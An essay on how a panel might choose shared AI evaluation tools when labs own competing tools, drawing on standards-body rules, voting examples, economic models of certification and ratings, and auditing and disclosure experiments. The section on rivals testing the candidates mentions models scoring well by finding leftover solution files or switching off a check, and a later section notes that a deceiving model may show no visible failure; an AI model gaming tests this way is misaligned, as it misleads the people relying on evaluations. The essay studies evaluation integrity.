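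The panel could sort finished tools the same way. It would first drop any tool that can't do the job, such as one that doesn't run on Lab B's models, then compare the rest on independence and ease of checking. X could remain a candidate if anyone could rerun it and inspect its answer key, but Lab A's ownership would count heavily against it if only Lab A had seen the questions. This order works poorly if a rich company has the only capable tool, because the panel then has nothing to compare in the second step. If that tool were X, the panel would do better to pay for improvements to Z and reopen the call than to select X for lack of an alternative.

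Publishing draft criteria lets outsiders spot any that favour a particular product. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on the draft testing practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) until 31 March 2026, and the international network built its guidance partly on that draft. Companies whose models are tested also write proposals. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations, and OpenAI hopes it will inform future standards. OpenAI knows a great deal about testing frontier models, so a panel should read its advice but let OpenAI's rivals comment before adopting any of it.

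It also helps to follow OMB's preference for performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. For example, requiring the tool to run on any model with a public interface, rather than on Lab A's agent platform, avoids deciding the contest in X's favour. OMB also expects agencies to give less scrutiny to test methods that are mainly empirical than to standards that depend on less objective factors. That principle fits AI less well. An AI benchmark looks empirical because it produces a number, but the number depends on which tasks the builder chose and how it weighted them.

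A panel can score many candidates against published criteria. *BetterBench* (2024) applied one quality framework to 24 AI benchmarks. A good score is evidence of careful work, but it doesn't show whether Lab B would accept a test that Lab A owns.

### Opening the call and setting the terms

The American National Standards Institute's *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) turns OMB's general attributes into detailed rules that US standards bodies must follow to get ANSI's approval. Participants must not face undue financial barriers, and their voting rights can't depend on joining an organisation. In AI the largest barrier may be the cost of computing, since a university group could build a good test but be unable to afford to run it on every frontier model. The panel could remove that barrier by running all the entries itself.

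Builders and panel members should declare their interests, including the recent jobs, job offers and donors' shareholdings that Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1's checklist. ANSI also uses such declarations to classify committee members by interest. It considers at least three categories, which are producers, users and general interest, and takes members' funding into account. A professor who gets most of her research money from Lab A might therefore count as a producer, and her seat would count towards the limit on producers.

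Licence terms matter because a builder has the most power after its tool is chosen. OMB requires standards bodies to have patent policies under which owners license their technology to everyone without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable fee. Under both OMB's and ANSI's rules, the promise also binds whoever buys the patent later. This partly addresses takeovers, which the independence rules for AI evaluators mostly don't cover. If Lab A bought the builder of Z, a similar promise would stop Lab A from cutting off Lab B. But AI tools depend less on patents than on code, hosted services and secret questions, so the panel would have to write terms that cover those.

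ANSI also bars its standards from requiring a proprietary product, meaning one that nobody can obtain or recreate without the owner's consent. An American National Standard could describe a cyberattack test in detail but couldn't require everyone to buy X. A panel that adopted this rule could choose X only if Lab A let others rebuild and run it.

The panel should decide who may publish the results before any exist. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. In a contest between tools, a lab with such control could release only the trials in which its own tool did well.

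### Testing and attacking the candidates

In a public trial, the panel would run every tool on the same models and publish the settings and records. The models should include some whose abilities the panel already knows, such as an old model and a recent one with its safeguards removed. Any tool that ranks those two in the wrong order has failed, regardless of who owns it.

The international network's advice on running tests applies to such trials. Evaluators should keep complete logs and the exact versions of the model and code. When they adjust prompts or settings, they should use different questions from those used for the final result. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final result. In a contest, each builder could tune its tool on the larger part, and the panel could judge it on the smaller. If an automated judge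 marks the answers, people should also mark a representative sample.

Publishing everything would ruin some tests, because developers could train their models on the questions. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The panel could publish a sample and give the rest to the government institute, which has no model to train. Lab B would then have to trust the institute's account of the hidden questions, but that is easier than trusting Lab A's.

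Rivals are good at finding faults because they gain from each one. Lab B might show that a model with no hacking skill can score highly on X by finding solution files left in the test environment or by switching off a check it was about to fail. The network lists both tricks among the problems evaluators should look for. Lab B's motive hardly matters, since anyone can repeat the demonstration. Others can't check a score out of ten in this way, so a company's criticisms of a tool can be useful even if its ratings are unreliable.

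Rivals have little reason to report faults that help them both. If Z is too lenient with every model, Labs A and B may prefer not to report it. The institute, or outsiders rewarded for each confirmed fault, would have to look for leniency.

### Voting when some of the voters own the tools

Each panel member scores each tool from 0 to 10, and the tool with the highest average wins. The panel can treat the owners in three ways.

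| | X (owned by A) | Y (part-owned by B) | Z (nonprofit) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's score | 10 | 3 | 6 | |
| Lab B's score | 5 | 8 | 6 | |
| Institute's score | 6 | 7 | 7 | |
| Nonprofit's score | 6 | 6 | 7 | |
| **Average of all votes** | 6.75 | 6.0 | 6.5 | X |
| **Average if owners skip their own tool** | 5.67 | 5.33 | 6.5 | Z |
| **Average if both labs are recused** | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Z |

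When everyone votes, X wins only because Lab A gave it a 10. If the labs don't score their own tools, Z wins and X comes second, but Lab A's 3 for Y still counts. The two voters without a tool in the contest prefer Y to X, and Y comes second if neither lab votes. Second place matters if the panel wants a reserve.

The weaker rule also lets Lab A make its own tool, X, win by lowering its score for Z from 6 to 2. Z's average then falls to 5.5 and X wins with 5.67, although Lab A never voted on X. To prevent this, a recusal rule has to stop voters from scoring their own tool's competitors as well as the tool itself. If all the candidates compete with each other, a tool's owner can't vote at all.

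Full recusal leaves two voters, each with much more power. If the nonprofit raised its score for Y from 6 to 8, Y would win with 7.5. The panel would also lose the scores of the two members who probably know most about frontier models. Lab B's 5 for X may be an attempt to hurt a rival, or Lab B may have noticed a fault that the institute missed, and the panel can't tell which from the score alone. Asking the labs for written evidence instead of scores would keep most of their knowledge, in a form the institute could check.

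The loss of acceptance is harder to avoid. A voluntary panel can't make Lab A use a tool that two outsiders picked, and Lab A may feel less bound by a vote it had no part in. Here the danger seems small because both labs gave Z a 6. Z's lowest score is higher than X's (5) or Y's (3), so the losers would probably find it easiest to accept. The panel could use the lowest scores as a warning, but not as the deciding rule, because then either lab could eliminate any tool by giving it a zero.

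The remaining voters may not look neutral to everyone either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Suppose the nonprofit on the panel shares a major donor with the builder of Z, and Lab A demands that the nonprofit be recused too. If it is, the institute would have to decide alone, and it gave Y and Z the same score.

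Instead of removing owners, the panel could add neutral voters. ANSI's traditional limits allow no interest group more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. The labs hold two of the four seats, so this panel would meet the ordinary limit but not the safety one. Adding two members, perhaps a hospital that buys AI models and an insurer, would reduce the labs' share to a third. If both scored the tools as the institute did, Z would beat X by 6.67 to 6.5, even with all the labs' votes counted. That margin is so small that Lab A could still put X ahead by lowering its score for Z by two points.

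Putting the top-scoring tool to a second vote would give more protection. ANSI's example of a consensus rule requires most members to vote and at least two-thirds of those voting to approve. Under this rule, X would need approval from three of the four original members, or four of the six. The panel has no standard formula for balance to copy. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

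Labs A and B also have a legal reason to include other parties. Under US competition law, courts can condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, but a 2004 statute protects standards bodies from this treatment. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a suit by NSS Labs, which tested security software, against AMTSO, a body that sets standards for testing anti-malware products. The US Justice Department argued that the court shouldn't yet assume the statute protected AMTSO, because there was still a factual dispute over whether AMTSO met the statute's requirements of openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Two AI companies that chose a test between themselves would find it harder to claim that protection.

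### Reasons and appeals

The panel should publish the scores and its answer to each serious objection. ANSI requires standards bodies to tell every objector in writing what they did about the objection and why. Unresolved objections go to all voting members, who can then change their votes. Under this rule, if Lab B had shown that models can cheat on X, every voter would have to see the evidence before the decision became final.

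An appeal can overturn an approval on procedural grounds, as a recent dispute shows. After a hearing in August 2026, ANSI (2026) reversed its approval of a training standard for forensic document examiners, who analyse evidence such as disputed handwriting. Andrew Sulner, an examiner, argued that supporters of full-time training had dominated the committee and removed a long-standing part-time option. ANSI's review board reversed the approval solely because the standards body could produce no record of having investigated a written complaint that Sulner and six others made in January 2024. The board didn't decide whether anyone had dominated the committee, and it refused to restore the part-time option because it has no power over technical content. It also rejected Sulner's complaint that the standards body should have contacted the groups on his side directly, since sustained public notice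 was enough.

The board pointed out that one interest can dominate a committee even when the numbers are balanced. In *Decision of an ANSI Appeal*, Anderson (2026), who chairs the standards body, writes that the body offers six interest categories to achieve balance and will now reassess its procedures more broadly. Its application form had not asked about training, the subject of the dispute. An AI panel could make the same mistake if it counted developers, users and academics but overlooked that most of them depend on Lab A's money or software. The panel's categories should reflect who gains if a particular tool is selected.

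Two and a half years passed between the written complaint and the hearing, and an AI test could become useless in that time. Delay is a common problem in standards committees, so an AI panel would need deadlines of weeks for appeals. It would also need a separate process for correcting technical errors, such as a wrong answer key, because these can occur even when the procedure is fair, and an appeals board that rules only on procedure couldn't correct them.

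### Reviewing and replacing the tool

OMB tells agencies to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if technology or safety requires it. ANSI withdraws a standard after five years unless its developer has revised or reaffirmed it or obtained an extension. Five years is far too long for most AI benchmarks, which can stop distinguishing between the best models within months. But ANSI's default is worth copying because it requires supporters of an old tool to justify keeping it. An AI panel might let its choice expire after a year, or sooner if the hidden questions leaked or a tested company bought the tool's builder.

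A builder can also change a tool after the panel selects it. ANSI sends substantive changes to a proposed standard back for public comment, and a panel could do the same for new questions, new weights or a new automated judge. When the panel replaces a tool, it should run the old and new ones on the same models for a while so that people can tell whether a jump in scores comes from better models or an easier test.

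### One tool or several

The panel could also adopt more than one tool. OMB allows agencies to accept several standards for the same purpose, reasoning that this can increase flexibility, competition and choice and leave room for new solutions. The AI Evaluator Forum takes a similar view of evaluators, asking companies in its September letter to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

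Using several tools can limit the damage from one owner's bias. Suppose both labs' models deserve a score of 70, but X gives Lab A's model 75 and Y gives Lab B's model 71. Every other score from X, Y and Z is 70. Averaging the three tools' scores would put Lab A ahead, by 71.7 to 70.3, while taking the middle score would give both models 70. The middle score is wrong only when at least two tools are wrong in the same direction, as they might be if both labs' tools were too lenient.

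Combining tools can also improve a pass-or-fail decision. If each of three tools detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires at least two alarms would detect about 90% and wrongly flag 0.7%, which is better than any single tool on both counts. A rule that requires only one alarm would detect 99% but wrongly flag 14%. The gains shrink if the tools tend to make the same mistakes, so three tools that use the same automated judge and come from builders with the same funder may be little better than one.

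Running three tools costs more than running one, and a company may advertise only its best result. The panel would have to decide in advance how to handle conflicting results and require companies to report all the scores together. In return, the choice would be less contentious, because Lab A has less to gain from marking down Z if choosing Z doesn't rule out X.

The case for selecting several tools is weakest for a harness, because results from different tests are easier to compare when the tests run on the same software. It's strongest for interpretability tools. There are no known correct answers to check their results against, so agreement between tools that different builders made by different methods is one of the few checks available.

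## What economic theory predicts

An open selection process works only if builders, evaluators and voters respond to its rules as the designers expect. Economists have modelled such responses for companies that want a certificate, a credit rating or a place in a technical standard. Three of these models fit the choice of a shared AI tool fairly well, and a fourth model is about AI benchmarks. All four show what self-interested people would do under stated assumptions, so they are useful only as far as those assumptions hold for AI evaluation.

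### Choosing a friendly endorser

A start-up that has built a test for deception in AI models might ask an industry association or a government institute to endorse it. The association would probably agree, but its endorsement would persuade few regulators. The institute's endorsement would persuade more people but be harder to get. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analysed this trade-off for owners of technologies in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, an owner picks the friendliest certifier that users will still believe. Weaker technologies therefore need stricter certifiers, and their owners have to offer users more concessions.

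Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model briefly. Compared with what users already have, a technology is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to them, where *a* is the strength everyone can see, *b* is hidden quality, and *c* is the value of concessions such as a free licence. The certifier learns *b* and endorses the technology if

$$a+b+c+\alpha\,\pi(c)\ge 0$$

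Here π(*c*) is the owner's profit, which falls as concessions grow, and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A friendly certifier has a high α, so it will endorse some technologies that leave users worse off. Users know this and adopt an endorsed technology only if

$$a+c+E[\,b\mid \text{endorsed}\,]\ge 0$$

In other words, the average hidden quality of what the certifier endorses has to make up for any visible weakness.

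For example, take two deception tests whose hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. The well-documented one has a visible value of −2, and the obscure one has a visible value of −8. Either builder would earn 10 if users adopted its test. Either could also let outsiders inspect and rebuild its test, which would be worth 2 to users but would cut the builder's profit to 7.5.

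| | Well-documented test | Obscure test |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the concession** | | |
| Average hidden quality users require | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of endorsement | 80% | 20% |
| Expected profit | 8 | 2 |
| **With the concession** | | |
| Average hidden quality users require | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of endorsement | 100% | 40% |
| Expected profit | 7.5 | 3 |

If a certifier endorses every well-documented test above −6, it endorses 80% of them, and those average 2, which is just enough for this type of test. The concession hurts the builder of the well-documented test but helps the builder of the obscure one. Even with the concession, the obscure test needs a certifier that gives the builder's profit a weight of only about 0.53, compared with 0.8 for the well-documented test.

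A strict endorser is therefore not a sign of a better tool. Both builders choose the most lenient certifier that users will accept, so on average users gain nothing from either endorsed test. They would gain if someone else chose the certifier. An institute that ignored the builder's profit would endorse only 40% of the well-documented tests, but each would be worth 4 to users on average. Lerner and Tirole, however, find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation of attractive ones reduces social welfare. But welfare in such models normally includes the owner's profit, which matters less to parties who need an accurate test.

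All of this depends on users knowing how friendly each certifier is to builders. If regulators mistook the industry association for a neutral body, every builder would seek its endorsement. The model also assumes a wide choice of certifiers. Chiao and colleagues show that when there are few, friendly bodies may demand large concessions and strict ones may demand little to attract strong technologies. Few organisations could credibly endorse a test of frontier AI models, so a builder's concessions may be a poor guide to how strict its endorser is.

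A builder might also apply to several endorsers and mention only the one that said yes. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers may keep rejections secret because applicants want to avoid the stigma and because secrecy can increase a certifier's market power. If three endorsers each have a 20% chance of endorsing a bad test by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, a builder that submits a bad test to all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one endorsement. An open call that publishes every application and decision would let users see the rejections.

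### When an evaluator flatters its client

An evaluator's own temptations are the subject of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, a company that wants to sell an investment asks an agency to rate it, and pays only if it decides to have the rating published. No company pays for a bad rating, so an agency that honestly reports a bad investment earns nothing that day. A false good rating earns the fee but puts the agency's future income at risk. The agency flatters its client when

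$$\text{fee} > e\,p\,\rho$$

where *e* is the chance that the agency's private assessment is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment fails, and ρ is the future income it would lose if investors found out. Multiplying *e* by *p* gives the chance of detection.

An AI evaluator might gain 10 from a flattering report but lose 40 in future income if caught. If its private assessments are right 80% of the time and a bad model fails visibly 25% of the time, the chance of detection is 20%. The expected loss is then 8, less than the gain, so the evaluator flatters. If bad models fail visibly 37.5% of the time, the chance of detection rises to 30% and the expected loss to 12, so it reports honestly. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the chance of detection is 25%.

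Clients will pay for inflated ratings only if some investors believe them. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors take ratings at face value and others understand the agency's incentives. If everyone understood those incentives, a rating that was always good would be worthless and nobody would buy it. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose a false rating. A rule that lets fund managers buy only highly rated investments also gives them a reason to accept ratings without checking, even if they are not naive. A law that treated a benchmark score as proof that an AI model is safe could give companies that buy AI a similar reason to accept scores without checking.

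Competition between agencies can make good reports less reliable, because it lets clients shop around. Suppose half of all models are safe and each evaluator is honest and independently right 80% of the time. With one evaluator, 20% of the models that get a good report are unsafe. If developers can hire two and publish whichever report they like, 27% of the models with a good report are unsafe. If they have to publish both, only 6% of the models with two good reports are unsafe. The second evaluator adds useful information, but developers can hide it by shopping around. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a company could shop in a similar way by privately testing several versions of its model.

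In the model, two honest agencies are worse than one honest agency but better than one that flatters. Competition doesn't necessarily make flattery more tempting. A second good rating is worth less to the client than the first, so each agency can charge less for a good rating, though each probably also has less future income to lose.

Dave and colleagues simulated an AI evaluator that depends on the companies it tests for revenue. In two runs driven by language models, this dependence widened the gap between scores and user satisfaction. They removed the usual reporting delay, which made the effect as large as possible. The result therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in practice.

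Bolton and colleagues recommend combining three remedies: clients should pay before they see the rating, agencies should disclose every rating they produce, and a regulator should oversee their methods. Paying up front removes the immediate reward for inflating ratings, but clients could still shop for the best rating unless agencies disclose them all. Lazy agencies would also be paid as much as careful ones, so someone has to check their methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on pay that depends on findings addresses only the reward for inflating ratings. The model also predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more for important clients, and evaluators of frontier AI models have only a handful of potential clients.

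In an extension of the model, the seller of a badly rated investment can also improve it just enough to get a good rating. This reduces total welfare because the improvement serves only to sell more to trusting investors. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because if a company makes a dangerous AI model just safe enough to pass, the test has worked, provided that the model's behaviour has improved and not only its score.

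### Holding out for agreement

Parties that have several good candidates may still disagree about which one to share. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee in which two members back rival proposals and neither can pay the other to give in. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's, and both hold out until one concedes. The member with the worse proposal concedes first, because it has less to gain from winning and expects its rival's proposal to be better. Requiring agreement therefore selects the better proposal, but after a delay.

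The delay depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, the winner receives *Wq* and the loser *Lq*. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, and the share of the value that survives the wait is

$$\delta(q)=\left[\frac{K(q)}{\mu}\right]^{v}$$

where *q* is now the quality of the losing proposal, μ is average quality, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than *q*. With no vested interest, *v* is zero and nothing is lost. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the losing tool has a quality of 6, 64% of the value survives when the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and 41% when it gets three times as much.

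In the model, an AI panel loses the same share of value as other committees, even though its tests go out of date quickly, because impatient members concede sooner.

A neutral member who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal can still help by ending the wait with a coin toss. If the spread of quality is the same and the winner gets twice as much as the loser, the best time for the toss is when the backer of any proposal with quality below about 3.3 would already have conceded. The table shows the average quality of the chosen tool, reduced by the value lost to waiting.

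| Quality of the two tools | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Toss a coin after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 6 and 9 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

Waiting is worthwhile when one tool is poor, because its backer soon gives up, but when both are good, the wait is long and getting the better tool doesn't justify it. Few laboratories would accept a coin toss, but Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral member with a tie-breaking vote could serve the same purpose. On an AI panel, a government institute could hold that vote. A deadline alone would be less effective, because a committee that misses it can start again.

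Rules that narrow the gap between winning and losing also shorten the wait for agreement. A promise to license the chosen tool to everyone on fair terms reduces the winner's advantage and gives the loser more. Choosing a tool early, before laboratories have built products around their own, would also help, though the panel would know less about which tool is better. Meeting more often probably wouldn't speed up agreement much, because the members are waiting for each other to give in.

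Farrell and Simcoe assume that only quality determines how long a member will hold out. They acknowledge that large firms are often less eager for a standard than small ones, in which case large firms' proposals would win more often than their quality warrants. They also assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no agreement, which is harder to accept for AI. A laboratory can keep publishing results from its own tests, and one that expects to do badly on any shared test has no reason to concede, so its persistence would not be evidence of its proposal's quality.

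### Influencing the design of a benchmark

In the model by Esposito and Zhang, companies try harder to influence a benchmark when more money depends on the score and when the design process is more open to influence (a higher λ). Each company increases its effort until any more would cost more than it brings in.

A simple version of their equations can connect the weights to the company's own score, which the originals don't do. Suppose the company puts in effort ℓ, each unit of effort raises its score by λ points, each point is worth *R*, and the effort costs ℓ²/2. The company then chooses ℓ = *R*λ, and its score rises by *R*λ². Halving the value of a point would halve this bias, while halving λ would cut it to a quarter. These exact proportions depend on the cost formula.

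Higher stakes can thus have opposite effects on model companies and evaluators. Model companies try harder to influence scores when more money depends on them, while an evaluator with more future income to lose has a stronger reason to resist that influence.

Even a builder with no wish to favour anyone may spend too little on its tool. Esposito and Zhang point out that a builder receives only part of the value that a valid benchmark creates. If it receives a fifth, it won't spend $1 million on an improvement worth $4 million in total, because its own share would be only $800,000. This is an argument for public or pooled funding.

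They also conclude that a benchmark's live questions should be secret and its procedures open. This is sensible advice, but the model adds little support for it, because two of the model's starting assumptions are that publishing questions makes a benchmark decay faster and that open procedures improve its upkeep.

### When nobody can check the tool soon

In the ratings model, bad investments fail publicly, and Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can then tell whether the agency lied, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. It fits tests for deception in AI models badly, because a model that deceives people successfully produces no visible failure. If the chance of detection is 2%, the evaluator with 40 to lose faces an expected loss of only 0.8, and it would need more than 500 at stake to give up a gain of 10. Slow detection also weakens the incentive. If the chance is 30% but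 the truth takes five years to emerge, an evaluator that discounts the future by 20% a year values the expected loss at 4.8 instead of 12. This is less than the gain of 10, so the evaluator gives a flattering result.

The other models also assume that someone knows how good the technology is. Lerner and Tirole's certifier learns its hidden quality, but a government institute may be unable to tell whether an interpretability tool detects deception. Its endorsement would then add no information, however strict it tried to be. In Farrell and Simcoe's committee, each member knows the quality of its own proposal. But a builder that wrongly believed its tool was good would hold out as long as a builder whose tool was good.

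A panel could plant known flaws in a model and check whether the tool finds them. This would raise the chance of catching the tool's failures within weeks, but only for flaws that someone knows how to plant.

### When the builder also sells the product

A credit rating agency earns a fee from its client, but an AI company that builds a benchmark also earns money from the models it measures. If a flattering score brought in 60 from extra sales as well as the 10, the company would need more than 233 at stake to stay honest when the chance of detection is 0.3. A large laboratory might have that much to lose, since customers who caught it cheating could stop trusting its models as well as its benchmark. The ratings model can't show whether this larger potential loss outweighs the extra gain from cheating. It also leaves out marking rivals down, because nobody in it gains from someone else's bad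 rating.

Lerner and Tirole extended their model to owners that also sell products in the market where users compete. That is closer to the position of an AI laboratory, but a benchmark's owner can benefit when rivals score badly, whereas the owner of a technical standard often benefits when rivals use its technology successfully.

In an earlier model by Bolton and colleagues, banks sell investment products and advise customers on which ones to buy. Competition reduces the banks' incentive to oversell, because each needs credible advice to set its products apart. AI companies that publish results from their own tests may face similar pressure. If they all adopted one company's benchmark, that pressure would weaken, because buyers would have fewer competing results to compare with the benchmark's.

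## Experiments on who pays the evaluator and on disclosure

Economic theory predicts that an evaluator will judge a client too favorably if the client can switch to another evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy on real auditors by changing who chose, paid and checked them. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people who work for one side can judge fairly, and whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects anyone.

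### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The written safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that auditors were skipping some measurements.

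The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to get this kind of audit. The old system continued at 240 of them. For the other 233, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change four things in 2009 and 2010:

- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
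- **Re-checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest earned 35,000 or 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants that were under the old system. The auditors of those plants didn't know that this might happen. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

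| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| The same, according to re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

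The new rules changed how individual audit firms behaved, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. Across the two years, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

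About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. This result is less solid than the one on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties mostly for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an honest report. Better AI evaluations would likewise do little to make models safer if nobody acted on a bad result.

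### Four remedies in one package

Every plant in the new system got all of the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An unchecked auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings.

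Two findings offer clues about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But accuracy pay began for all these plants at once, so something else that changed that January could explain the jump. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if a college had recently re-checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

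Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation. Taking all the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than taking none, while the new system paid only 21,000 rupees more than the old one. Most auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to guess.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for the package but weak evidence for pooled payment alone. It also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

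### When the evaluator believes the biased result

Many Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false, but people can also be biased without knowing it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports laboratory evidence of this. Participants estimated the value of a company for sale, some on the buyer's side and others on the seller's. Those on the seller's side gave higher values, and the difference remained when participants gave private estimates and the researchers paid them for accuracy. If they had been exaggerating on purpose, they should have stopped once it cost them money. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased estimates.

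This result seems to conflict with the evidence from Gujarat, where accuracy pay apparently helped. Bazerman and others had argued that auditors deeply involved with a client can't remain impartial, and Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment as a test of whether better incentives could overcome such ties. The incentives largely did, but a pollution reading leaves little room for sincere disagreement. An auditor who wants to be accurate can take the sample and send it to a laboratory. An estimate of a company's value depends on which facts seem important, and accuracy pay can't help people who don't realise they are weighing the facts unfairly.

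AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Counting a model's correct answers to mathematics problems is like reading a pollution meter. Deciding whether a model lied or made an honest mistake is more like valuing a company. An evaluator paid by the model's developer might sincerely see a mistake where a rival's evaluator sees a lie. Re-checking evaluators' work and paying them for accuracy should work well for the first kind of task. For the second, hiding which company made the model would help more, because people can't favour a company they can't identify. Hiding it is easy when people score short written answers, but almost impossible when the evaluator works inside the developer's offices.

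### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. The current rules for AI evaluators also rely heavily on it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well disclosure works by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it closely suggested a value. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

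Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when their interests matched the guesser's, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the guesser knew about the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but by less than the extra $4, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues say that some advisers felt a warning made it fair to exaggerate, and some exaggerated more because they expected the guesser to discount the advice.

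The same researchers tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. If a company discloses that it owns the benchmark on which its model scored 90, a reader still doesn't know whether to subtract two points or twenty. A score from an outsider's test of the same skill would give the reader some idea.

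The coin-jar setup differs from AI evaluation in ways that might make disclosure look worse than it is. The advisers had little reputation to protect, and the guessers had no way to check what they said. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment with several jars, in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Builders of AI benchmarks compete for users only until the parties settle on one shared tool.

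Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms seem to reduce the harmful effects in some studies. But they argue that many of the favourable results come from artificial settings in which the person disclosing a conflict is obviously lying on purpose. Readers can discount a deliberate lie more easily than the slight bias of a sincere, competent expert, which is probably the usual case among AI evaluators.

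In some experiments, disclosure also made people feel more pressure to follow advice, even though they trusted it less. A regulator who rejects a tool just after its builder has declared a stake may seem to accuse the builder of dishonesty. Private voting would relieve some of that pressure.

Conflicts are still worth disclosing. The guessers could respond to a disclosure only by discounting the advice, but a selection panel can take away the conflicted person's vote if it knows about the conflict. Disclosure is therefore much more useful to a panel with that power than to a reader who has only the final score.

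### A common fund for AI evaluators

The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would copy two parts of the Gujarat package. The fund, rather than the companies that pay into it, would choose the evaluators and pay them. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

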